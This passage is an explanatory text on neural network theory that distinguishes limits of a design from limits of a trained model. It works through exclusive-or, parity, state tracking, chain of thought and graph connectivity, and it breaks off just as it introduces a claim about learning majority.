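# Limits of the design and limits of the trained model: when an architecture could support an ability that training did not instil

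## What it means for a limit to lie in the design or in the trained model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers fix the program's structure, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. If the trained network fails at a task, it may be because no weights would let that structure do the task, in which case more training will not help and the engineers have to change the structure. It may also be that suitable weights exist but training did not find them, in which case better data or different starting weights may be enough.

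The difference matters whenever someone concludes from one model's failure at a task that models of its kind cannot do it. The two kinds of failure can produce identical outputs, even on a task with only four possible inputs.

### Weights, training and the transformer

A network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias, which counts as one more weight) and passes the sum through a fixed function. Hidden units are those whose outputs go only to other units. In their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) use "architecture" to mean the network's overall structure, including how many units it has and how they connect. The design, in the sense that determines what a network could do, is broader and includes everything engineers decide before training, such as the network's size, the precision of its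 arithmetic, the way it receives input and the number of computing steps it may take per answer.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss. A common choice is the mean squared error: take the difference between each output and the right answer, square it, and average over the examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight it computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and it moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction. With θ for all the weights together, J for the loss and η for the step size, one step is

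θ ← θ − η∇J(θ).

Where all the slopes are zero the weights stop moving, whether or not the loss is low at that point.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe nearly every deep learning algorithm as a combination of a dataset, a loss, an optimisation procedure and a model. The model is the design. The other parts, along with the starting weights and the length of training, make up the training recipe. Running a recipe once on a design produces one trained instance.

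Most current arguments about what networks cannot do concern the transformer, the design behind large language models. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, attention carries information between positions in the text. For each position, the network scores that position and every earlier one, and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by weights and averages the results, counting each according to its share. A small network without loops then processes each position separately.

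The top of the stack outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again. An answer of twenty tokens takes twenty passes, all with the same weights, and each pass takes in everything the model has written so far. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back in this way.

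### Two definitions

Mathematically, a design is a family of functions f_θ, one for each θ in Θ, the set of weight settings the design allows. Training picks one of these functions, with weights θ̂. A task consists of inputs, the right answers to them, and a standard, such as "every answer correct" or "99% correct on numbers of up to twenty digits".

- **Design-level limitation:** for every θ in Θ, f_θ falls short of the standard.
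- **Instance-level limitation:** for at least one θ in Θ, f_θ meets the standard, and the trained f_θ̂ does not.

When a network fails at a task, either every setting of its weights would fail, which is a limit of the design, or at least one setting would succeed, which is a limit of the trained model. A single working set of weights, however it was found, therefore disproves a claim that the limit lies in the design. Proving such a claim requires an argument that covers all settings. Accumulating failed training runs does not provide one, because even a toy network with 100 one-bit weights has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, and a thousand runs sample only a thousand of them.

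A design can express a task if some parameter setting θ performs it. This definition doesn't cover how to find θ, and a small example is enough to show that whether such a θ exists and how to find it are separate questions.

### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two binary inputs is 1 if they differ, as in (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 if they are the same, as in (0,0) and (1,1).

Take first a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. To be right on all four inputs its weights would have to satisfy four inequalities:

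- (0,0) gives 0: b ≤ 0
- (1,0) gives 1: w₁ + b > 0
- (0,1) gives 1: w₂ + b > 0
- (1,1) gives 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which is the same as w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b is positive. But the last line requires the opposite, so no weights satisfy all four lines, and the limit lies in the design.

Adding two hidden units removes this limit. The first, h₁, fires (outputs 1) if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, and the second, h₂, fires if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5.

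| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h₁ computes "or", h₂ computes "and", and the output is h₁ minus h₂. Chiang's course notes, *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), contain the same construction with rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

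Gradient descent needs slopes, and a threshold has none to offer: its output is flat except at the jump. So replace each hidden threshold with tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at zero, and let the output unit simply add:

f(x) = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + d, where h_j = tanh(w_j1 x₁ + w_j2 x₂ + c_j).

This design can also do the task. With all four incoming weights set to 10, the hidden biases to −5 and −15, the outgoing weights to ½ and −½, and d to zero, the output is about 0.00005 on (0,0) and (1,1), and about 0.9999 on the other two inputs.

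Now train it on all four examples with squared error, starting with every weight at zero. Writing e for the error f(x) − y on an example, where y is the right answer, the slopes are:

- for an outgoing weight v_j, twice the average of e·h_j
- for an incoming weight w_ji, twice the average of e·v_j·(1 − h_j²)·x_i
- for a hidden bias c_j, twice the average of e·v_j·(1 − h_j²)
- for the output bias d, twice the average of e

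At the start each h_j is zero, because tanh(0) = 0, and each v_j is zero by choice. Every slope except the one for d has one of these as a factor, so it is zero whatever the errors are. The slope for d is 2(d − ½), since half of the right answers are 1. A step of gradient descent therefore changes only d. The h_j and v_j are still zero after the step, so every later step also changes only d. With an ordinary small step size, d rises from 0 to ½ and stays there. The network then outputs 0.5 for every input, with a loss of 0.25, however long training goes on.

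The problem extends beyond weights that start at zero. Goodfellow and colleagues note that two hidden units with the same inputs must start with different weights, or a deterministic procedure will keep updating them in the same way. Two units that stay identical can compute only what a single unit could. With a single hidden tanh unit, the output exceeds ½ on just one side of a threshold on a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and the four inequalities above rule that out for exclusive-or. A symmetrical start therefore confines training to a part of Θ where the network cannot compute exclusive-or, although the design can with other weights.

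The same book also covers a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with no hidden units and no threshold. Solving exactly for the weights that minimize squared error gives w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b = ½, so the best linear model outputs 0.5 for every input. The tanh network that started at zero computes the same function. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two, although the tanh design allows a nearly perfect answer and the linear design allows nothing better than 0.5.

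### Four questions to put to a failure

Someone who claims that a network "can" do something may be answering any of four questions, and people who disagree about the claim are often answering different ones.

| Question | A case in which the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the task expressible by the design? | Exclusive-or with one threshold unit |
| Is it learnable by this recipe, with good probability and at a feasible cost? | Exclusive-or with two tanh units and all weights starting at zero |
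| Did this run learn it? | Exclusive-or with two rectified linear units and an unlucky random start |
| Does the ability show in behaviour? | A language model that gives the right answer only if the user words the question in another way |

Each question assumes that the answer to the ones above it is yes, apart from an occasional lucky run. The last question is about latent ability, where the current weights are already good enough but something about how people use the model hides the ability.

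The difference between what a network can express and what it can learn appeared early in the field's history. In 1969, researchers knew that a network with hidden units could compute exclusive-or, but they had no broadly effective procedure for training one. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) opens with the present-day form of this problem, giving three possible reasons why training fails. The model may have overfitted its data (matched the examples without learning the rule behind them), the loss may be too rugged for gradient descent to find the lowest point, or no assignment of weights may compute the task at all.

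In the table's unlucky start, the biases are zero and all four incoming weights are negative. If the software draws each weight at random, with negative and positive equally likely, this happens in one start out of sixteen. Both hidden units then output zero on all four inputs, and their slopes are zero too (by convention, software takes the slope of a rectified linear unit at exactly zero to be zero). Again only the output bias moves, and the network settles at 0.5. The remedy is to draw new weights and run the recipe again.

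Retraining the tanh network that starts at zero changes nothing because every run is identical, so the recipe has to change. Real cases are harder to sort, because a recipe with random elements has some probability of success that nobody knows in advance. Twenty failures in twenty independent runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 14%.

Missing data deserve separate treatment, although data are formally part of the training recipe. If a network is trained on only three of the four inputs, leaving out (1,1), both "or" and exclusive-or fit the data perfectly. Which one the network learns depends on its random starting weights and the optimiser's biases. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the data do not include the correct output for (1,1), the only input on which the two functions differ.

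"Learnable" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the training recipe, because any expressible task is trivially learnable if the weights start at a known solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) makes this point about contrived starting points. It also cautions that most theorems on the difficulty of learning cover the worst function in some class, and leave open how hard it is to learn a particular function of interest. One exception is parity, the extension of exclusive-or to many inputs, which tests whether the number of ones is odd. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn parity once inputs are long enough.

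### Where the error comes from

Learning theory has a quantitative version of the same distinctions. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split the error of a trained model into three parts. Write R(f) for the average loss of a function f over all the inputs it will meet in use, and consider four functions:

- f*, the best function of any kind
- f_F*, the best function in the family F that the design provides
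- f_n, the member of F with the lowest loss on the n training examples
- f̃_n, the member of F that the optimiser actually returns, whose training loss lies within some tolerance ρ of the minimum

The excess error of the trained model is then

R(f̃_n) − R(f*) = [R(f_F*) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F*)] + [R(f̃_n) − R(f_n)],

and Bottou and Bousquet take the average of each bracket over the possible training sets. The brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Approximation error depends on the task and the design alone. If the standard for the task is an average loss of at most ε, a design-level limitation means simply that R(f_F*) is greater than ε. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample of examples, and optimisation error from not finding the minimum.

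If all four inputs of exclusive-or are equally common, each of the three kinds of error can produce a loss of 0.25 on its own. We therefore can't tell the source of the error from the loss alone. The linear model's loss is all approximation error, and the loss of the tanh network that starts at zero is all optimisation error. A network trained on three examples that learned "or" is wrong by 1 on one input in four, and its loss is all estimation error.

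Reducing one part of the error can increase another. A larger family F lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because more of its members fit any given sample. More examples lower the estimation error but take more computing time. A looser tolerance ρ saves time but increases the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet point out that when time is limited, stopping short of the minimum lets the procedure process more examples and may reduce the total error. Accepting some optimisation error in a large model may therefore be a reasonable use of computing time. Their division of the error into parts also applies to networks with hidden units, but their detailed results on rates do not, because those results assume convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum.

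This decomposition is of limited use for diagnosis because nobody can compute f_F* or f_n for a large network, and so the three terms can't be measured separately. The average error over inputs can also be tiny even when the network fails on every member of a rare class, such as multiplications of very long numbers.

Goodfellow and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between two kinds of capacity. Representational capacity is the family of functions that a learning algorithm can choose from by varying the parameters. Effective capacity may be smaller because of further restrictions, such as an imperfect optimiser. In practice, they write, the algorithm does not find the best function in the family, only one that greatly reduces the training error. A design-level limitation puts a task outside the representational capacity, but a training recipe can fail to teach a task on every run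 even when the task is well within that capacity.

A model can also fail when it has more capacity than it needs. The book fits three curves to points that come from a quadratic function. A straight line misses the pattern because it cannot bend, while a quadratic matches it. A polynomial of degree nine includes every quadratic as a special case, but it still fails. It has more parameters than there are data points, so infinitely many parameter settings pass through all the points exactly, and the fitted curve has a deep valley between two of the points that the true function lacks.

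### Why "could in principle" needs a size

The degree-nine polynomial could in principle have been right, and the same is almost always true of a neural network. This follows from the universal approximation theorem, a group of results from around 1989. They show that a network with one layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy, if it has enough hidden units. The early versions covered units with an S-shaped response such as tanh, and later ones extended the result to rectified linear units. For functions of binary inputs the match can be exact, as Chiang's notes also show. One crude method turns the network into a lookup table by giving each input pattern its own hidden unit, which fires only for that pattern, and storing the answers in the output weights.

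If size were left open, hardly any task would be beyond a design, and the term "design-level limitation" would be useless. The theorem gives no bound on the number of units, and Goodfellow and colleagues show by counting how large a network may need to be in the worst case. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign a yes or a no to each input. For two bits that makes 16 functions, and a single threshold unit can compute all of them except exclusive-or and its opposite. Picking one function out of 2^(2ⁿ) takes 2ⁿ bits of information, which a trained network has to store in its weights. A design with P weights of k bits each has at most 2^(kP) settings. To express every yes-or-no function of 50 bits with 16-bit weights, it would need at least 2⁴⁶ of them, about 70 trillion.

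The count proves that smaller designs miss nearly all functions, without identifying a specific one. The functions people want computed are seldom typical, because they have structure, and that structure can allow a small network to compute them. Depth matters as well as size, because some functions that a deep network represents compactly require exponentially many hidden units in a network with a single hidden layer.

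A claim about what an architecture can do should also state the numerical precision and input length. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128. If attention is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, changing one token may shift the average by about a thousandth, and rounding erases a shift that small when the average is near 1. Weights that work in exact arithmetic, or on short texts, may therefore fail because of rounding alone.

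*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on large language models, collects results on transformers that show the same dependence. A 2019 proof shows that, for any function from sequences to sequences, some transformer can approximate it, with a number of layers that grows exponentially with the length of the input or the size of the vectors. Work from 2018 shows that a standard transformer of finite precision is not Turing complete, meaning that it cannot carry out every computation that a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory can. Applying the layers repeatedly can lift that restriction.

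The survey also covers finite-state automata, simple machines that read symbols one by one and are always in one of a fixed number of internal states. For any such machine, some transformer can imitate it on T symbols with a depth proportional to the logarithm of T. This depth grows slowly, only doubling when the input goes from a thousand symbols to a million. But the construction uses a deeper transformer for longer inputs. Any single transformer has a fixed depth, so the construction only guarantees that it can imitate the machine up to some input length.

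### What counts as part of the design

Because size is part of the design, two networks that differ only in their number of layers have different designs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a different boundary. It uses "expressivity" for what the transformer architecture can represent, independently of training, and "capacity" for what networks of finite depth and width achieve. Under these definitions, a failure classed as one of capacity, and expressly not as an expressivity impossibility, could still be one that no weights would fix at the given size. The boundary is a matter of choice, so a claim about limits is clear only if it specifies which boundary it uses.

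Whether a limit lies in the design can depend on whether the design includes the tokenizer. The tokenizer determines what reaches the network, but an engineer may well regard it as data preparation, because it is not a layer of the network and gradient descent does not change it. Suppose that a tokenizer converts all capitals to lower case, and that the task is to count the capitals in a sentence. "Polish" and "polish" arrive as the same tokens but require different answers, so every parameter setting θ fails on at least one of them. This is a limit of the design if the tokenizer is part of the design; otherwise, the same architecture could do the task if given different input.

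Most tokenizers for language models only regroup characters, so they lose no information about the text. If a whole word is one token, the network receives a number instead of the letters. It can still answer a question about the third letter if its weights store a table of each token's spelling, but it has to learn that table in training from whatever evidence about spelling the data contain. A tokenizer that keeps all the information therefore tends to make a task harder to learn, or make it require more weights, but a large enough design could still support it.

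The number of computing steps is the other test, and a single threshold unit is enough to run it. Give the unit two further inputs: h, its own previous output (0 at the beginning), and t, which is 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Let it fire if

x₁ + x₂ − 2h + t > 1.5.

On the first step h and t are zero, and the unit computes "and". On the second step t is 1, so the condition becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. For (0,1) and (1,0) the left side is 1 and the unit fires. For (0,0) it is 0, and for (1,1) it is 2 − 2 = 0, so the unit does not fire. The unit therefore computes exclusive-or in two steps, using the same weights in both. It could not do so in one step, because fixed values of h and t only shift the threshold, and the same four inequalities as before rule it out.

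Each pass through a transformer has a fixed depth, but when the model writes out intermediate text, each token brings another pass that can use the result of the last one. The same weights θ therefore define one function when the model must answer at once and another when it may write a thousand tokens first. A proof that no transformer of a given size can do a task in a single pass does not rule out that one of that size could do it with a chain of thought.

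## What proofs show about which weights exist and which training can reach

Four inequalities were enough to show that no setting of the weights lets a single threshold unit compute exclusive-or. Nobody can write out the corresponding inequalities for a transformer with billions of weights, so theorists instead show that some simpler machine can simulate the transformer whatever its weights are. They then look for tasks that the simpler machine cannot do.

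### A ceiling on what one pass can compute

The simpler machine is a threshold circuit, a set of gates connected without loops, each of which takes bits as input and outputs one bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the number of ones among its inputs is at least some fixed number k or, in the opposite version, at most k. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a task whose inputs can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

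TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no tasks that such a family can do under two restrictions. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, and the depth (the number of gates on the longest path from input to output) must stay the same for every n. Uniform TC⁰ also requires that one program, using very little memory, can write out the circuit for any n. Without this requirement, the wiring could contain answers that no program can work out. TC⁰ includes the multiplication and division of long numbers.

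Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can only do tasks in uniform TC⁰. Their main assumption is that the numbers inside the network have O(log n) bits of precision, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to store the position of any token, but too little to pack a long text into one vector.

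A function of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store it as a lookup table with a polynomial number of gates and very few levels. The operations at each position can be computed this way. Attention also has to add up n numbers, which threshold gates can do in a constant number of levels. One layer therefore needs a fixed number of levels however long the input is, and so does any fixed number of layers. The number of levels doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so the result holds for all of them.

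More precise arithmetic does not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from parallelism, which makes transformers efficient to train because the hardware can work on all positions at once. They conjecture that any design with this property will have a similar limit.

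### Tracking five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row and are rearranged according to a list of swaps. Swapping places 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE. Swapping places 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, and swapping 1 and 2 again gives EBCDA. The task is to name the order after n swaps. There are only 120 possible orders, and a person with a pencil can do the task easily by working through the list.

The task is harder to do in a few parallel rounds. Any two successive events combine into one rearrangement, so a machine can merge the events in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A million events take only twenty rounds. NC¹ is the class of tasks that circuits of two-input gates can do with depth that grows in this way, as the logarithm of n. It contains TC⁰ and is generally conjectured to be larger, but nobody has proved that it is.

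Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any task in NC¹. In the exact version given in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024), deciding whether a series of permutations of five objects returns them all to their original places is complete for NC¹, which means that simple constant-depth circuits can translate any other task in the class into this one. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so restricting the events to swaps does not make the task easier. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track the cups, they could do everything in NC¹, so the two classes would be equal.

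If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no weights let a fixed-depth transformer track five cups in one pass on lists of every length. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), constant-depth shortcuts exist when the group of rearrangements is solvable, an algebraic property that holds for up to four objects but not for five.

The cups stand for many practical tasks, such as following a chess game from a list of moves or tracking the variables in a program. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), one can convert any other state-tracking task in this family into one about permutations. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state forward, can express the solution directly. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that state-space models, a newer family that looks recurrent but trains in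 parallel, have the same limit as transformers. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's conjecture about parallelism.

### What a chain of thought adds

Now suppose the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new order then depends only on the last one written and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every possible step. A model with a fixed number of layers can store that table and apply it to lists of any length, provided the position encoding is precise enough for attention to find the next swap.

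Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover this case, as they point out, because a transformer in their formal model cannot read its own earlier output. If the transformer writes one state per event, the number of passes grows with the length of the list, and so does the total depth of the computation. Ten extra tokens for a list of any length would not be enough, since ten passes still have a fixed total depth. The limit on tracking cups therefore depends on both the design and the number of steps allowed.

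A model can fail even with a sufficient budget. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, ten models had to track room swaps through five documents of 1,000 events each. By reasoning alone, three solved all five documents and five solved at most one. Small error rates compound over so many steps, so a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

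For one small design, researchers have proved that a chain of thought adds an ability and that training instils it. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer without the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into shares. The network receives n examples of a linear rule y = w·x and has to output the d coefficients in w. With the best possible weights, one pass through the network performs a single step of gradient descent towards w, starting from zero. The paper's formula for the best step size implies that a fraction (d+1)/(n+d+1) of the squared error remains on average. With ten coefficients and twenty examples this is 35%, although twenty exact examples determine ten coefficients completely.

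If the network is allowed to write down its current estimate of w and read it back, the same layer can take one gradient step per pass and come very close to the true coefficients. Huang and colleagues also prove that training reaches weights that do this. Their proof assumes unlimited data, infinitely small training steps and training sequences that contain the correct intermediate estimates.

### Parity in one pass: the weights exist but are fragile

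Tracking five cups in one pass is probably impossible for long enough lists, but TC⁰ does contain parity, the test for an odd number of ones. The exclusive-or network with two hidden units extends to parity on n bits. Let h_k be a threshold gate that outputs 1 if there are at least k ones, and 0 otherwise. Then the alternating sum h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … ± h_n is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

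The TC⁰ upper bound does not rule out any task in TC⁰, but transformers may still be unable to do some of these tasks. In 2020 Hahn proved that, under two formal models of attention, no transformer computes parity at all input lengths. In the first model, each position attends only to the single position with the highest score. The second uses ordinary attention but assumes that a small change in a vector inside the network causes at most a proportionally small change in what follows. If the attention scores in the second model are bounded, each token in an input of length n receives a share of attention of at most a constant divided by n, so flipping one bit moves the output by at most an amount of order 1/n. But every flip changes the parity, so the outputs for odd and even strings get closer together as the strings grow.

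In 2022, Chiang and Cholak got around this by using layer normalisation to construct a transformer that computes parity, as *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) recounts. Layer normalisation, which real transformers contain, subtracts the mean from each vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. When the entries differ by very little, this division magnifies the differences, which violates Hahn's assumption about small changes.

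In one such network, every position in the first layer spreads its attention evenly and so computes the average of the bits, which is k/n if k of the n bits are ones. The encoding of position i contains the number i/n and a sign, +1 for odd positions and −1 for even ones. The small network at each position outputs 1/n with the position's sign if i/n equals k/n, and zero otherwise, so only position k contributes. The second layer averages over all positions and obtains about +1/n² if k is odd and −1/n² if k is even. (A start token in position 0 handles strings without ones.) For a thousand bits the result is about plus or minus one millionth, which layer normalisation then has to enlarge.

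Software implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This caps the magnification at 1/√ε, or about 316 at the common setting of 0.00001. Hahn and Rofin's bounds imply that, if ε is above zero, no single set of weights can keep the outputs for odd and even strings a fixed distance apart at every length. Whether the design can express parity at all lengths therefore depends on ε.

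The construction also needs very precise weights. If 600 of 1,000 bits are ones, position 600 should respond. Raising the weight that multiplies k/n by one part in 600 makes position 601 respond instead, which flips the answer. With ten times as many bits and the same proportion of ones, an increase of one part in 6,000 is enough to flip it. Similarly, small changes to one parameter in Chiang and Cholak's own network greatly increased the loss, and they could not find such a solution by gradient descent.

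Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity has this problem. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits it is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority (are more than half of the bits ones?) it grows like √n, and for reporting the first bit it is 1. Suppose a transformer computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, and a random vector of length ρ is added to its weights. If the network is wide compared with its depth, the mean squared change in the output comes close to 1 or exceeds it once the inputs are long enough, however small ρ is. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1.

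The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated minima of the loss. The loss rises very steeply around them, and more steeply the longer the inputs are. This also explains why length generalisation is difficult. Even if some weights compute parity exactly at every length, training stops near them, and weights that are only nearly right fail on long enough inputs.

Hahn and Rofin then trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. For parity, the sharpness of the minimum (how much the output changes when noise disturbs the weights) rose steadily with length. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, and hardly rose with length. In runs on 25 bits, the sharpness jumped when the loss suddenly fell to zero.

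Those runs also show that transformers can learn the parity of 25 bits by ordinary training, since 39 runs at that length converged. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge, so their results do not give the success rate. The theorem covers the limit of very long inputs and describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes through it. It also applies to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in language models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

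Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each new value depends only on the previous value and one new bit, so the sensitivity of a step no longer grows with n. Hahn and Rofin measured low sharpness even for strings of about 300 bits. Tracking the five cups needed a chain of thought because, if the conjecture holds, no single set of weights can do the task in one pass for lists of every length. Weights that compute the parity of 25 bits in one pass do exist, but writing out the steps makes suitable weights much easier for training to find.

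### Why gradients barely help when the subset is unknown

Parity is harder to learn when it depends on only some of the bits and the network has to discover which ones. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah explained why in 2017, and their argument applies to any network trained by gradient-based methods.

Write each of the d bits as +1 or −1, and let all inputs be equally likely. For a subset S of the bits, let χ_S(x) be their product, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1. A network f_θ that learns this target with squared error has the loss

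L_S(θ) = E[(f_θ(x) − χ_S(x))²],

where E is the average over inputs. Let g(x) be the derivative of f_θ(x) with respect to one of the weights. The slope of the loss for that weight is

2E[f_θ(x)·g(x)] − 2E[χ_S(x)·g(x)].

The left term is the same for every S, so gradient descent can learn about S only from the right term, the correlation between the target and the network's derivative.

Two different parities χ_S and χ_T are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and this is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half. There are 2^d subsets, and every function of d bits is a weighted sum of their parities. The parities thus behave like perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

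Σ_S E[χ_S(x)·g(x)]² = E[g(x)²].

The squared correlations with all 2^d parities share a fixed total. Averaged over the possible targets, the squared signal is

E[g(x)²] / 2^d.

For d = 30, the divisor is 1,073,741,824. The signal is found by taking the square root, and is typically about 33,000 times smaller than the derivative. In practice, a program estimates the derivative from m examples, with a random error of about 1/√m of its size. The program would need around 2³⁰ examples per step, as many as there are possible inputs, to detect the signal above this error. The calculation holds for any θ, so a larger network or a better starting point does not change the average. For most subsets, training follows nearly the same path as it would for any other subset.

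Training fails even though the data are enough to identify S. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to S. With thirty bits, forty random examples nearly always leave only one solution, which a standard method for solving linear equations finds quickly. The slopes of the loss, which training follows, contain hardly any of this information.

The result is an average over targets, so some targets can be easy. If the learner knows that S has only three bits, there are 4,060 candidates instead of a billion, and the average squared signal can be as large as 1/4,060 of E[g(x)²]. Hahn and Rofin cite work in which transformers learned such sparse parities well. The average gives no information about the parity of all the bits, which is a single target. The learner doesn't have to search for a subset in that case, and a design or starting point may happen to favour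 counting all the ones. With 25 bits, the average squared signal is about one part in 34 million, yet Hahn and Rofin's networks learned the parity of all 25. That task is difficult at greater lengths because the solution is fragile.

Intermediate steps also help with hidden subsets. In a chain of thought, the network can multiply two relevant bits, multiply the result by another, and continue until it has used all of S. If the training data include the correct value after each step, the network first has to identify one pair among 435 for d = 30, and later steps involve a similar number of options. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) proves that a transformer can learn hidden parities efficiently with intermediate steps. But whoever writes the correct intermediate values must already know the subset, so part of the gain comes from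 the information about the subset that those values contain.

### How a design limit can spoil training on easier cases

For graph connectivity, unlike in the parity examples, the limits of the design lead to the difficulties of training. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges, and the task is to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate clusters of ten fully connected nodes, they got almost none entirely right. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor additional layers fixed this.

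To find out whether such a result was evidence against the architecture, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the earlier ones. Its input is a table A with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and for each node paired with itself. If we multiply k copies of A together, the entry for two nodes is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges connects them. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, two to compute the scores and one to take the weighted average. Each layer can therefore triple the length of the paths covered, so L layers can cover paths of up to 3^L edges.

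They proved that suitable weights exist for every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most 3^L. They also proved that any network with non-negative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. This second proof does not cover all of Θ, which also includes negative weights. They allowed negative weights in training, and the same limit still appeared. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart, but both were unreliable on more distant pairs. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit in their tests.

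Two layers can handle a chain of ten nodes, whose longest path has nine edges, but the trained networks failed on the chains. Ye and colleagues trace this failure to the training data, where some random graphs contained connected nodes more than nine edges apart. Two layers cannot verify such a connection, but the loss still penalises the answer "not connected". The network can lower its loss on these pairs only by guessing, which it does by counting each node's edges. This usually works in random graphs, where two nodes with many edges each are usually connected. It fails when a graph consists of two separate clusters, because every node has many edges and the network wrongly labels every pair that spans both clusters as connected.

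The analysis divides the weights into a part that follows paths and a part that counts edges. Training on disconnected graphs shrinks the counting part, because that part wrongly predicts connections in them. Training on connected graphs that are too large for the network enlarges it. If graphs small enough for the network dominate the training data, the counting part shrinks to zero. The proof assumes the simplified transformer, non-negative weights, a particular symmetry and a modified loss.

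Removing the training graphs that are out of the network's reach fixes the problem. When Ye and colleagues trained the standard two-layer transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it solved the two chains and also generalised to the two clusters. One-layer networks, which can reach three edges, did best when the training graphs had diameters of up to three. With a maximum of two, they did not generalise to longer chains, and with a maximum of four, they struggled to learn the method at all. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

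The same design succeeded when trained on a subset of the same data, so the original failure on chains was a limit of the trained model, though the design limit had caused it indirectly. The two-layer network would still be unreliable on graphs with paths of ten edges or more, whatever its training data.

### The claim that gradient descent fails on majority

In *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) claim to have proved that transformers cannot learn the majority function by gradient descent. The claim is surprising because a single threshold unit can compute majority, and the function lacks parity's extreme sensitivity to its inputs.

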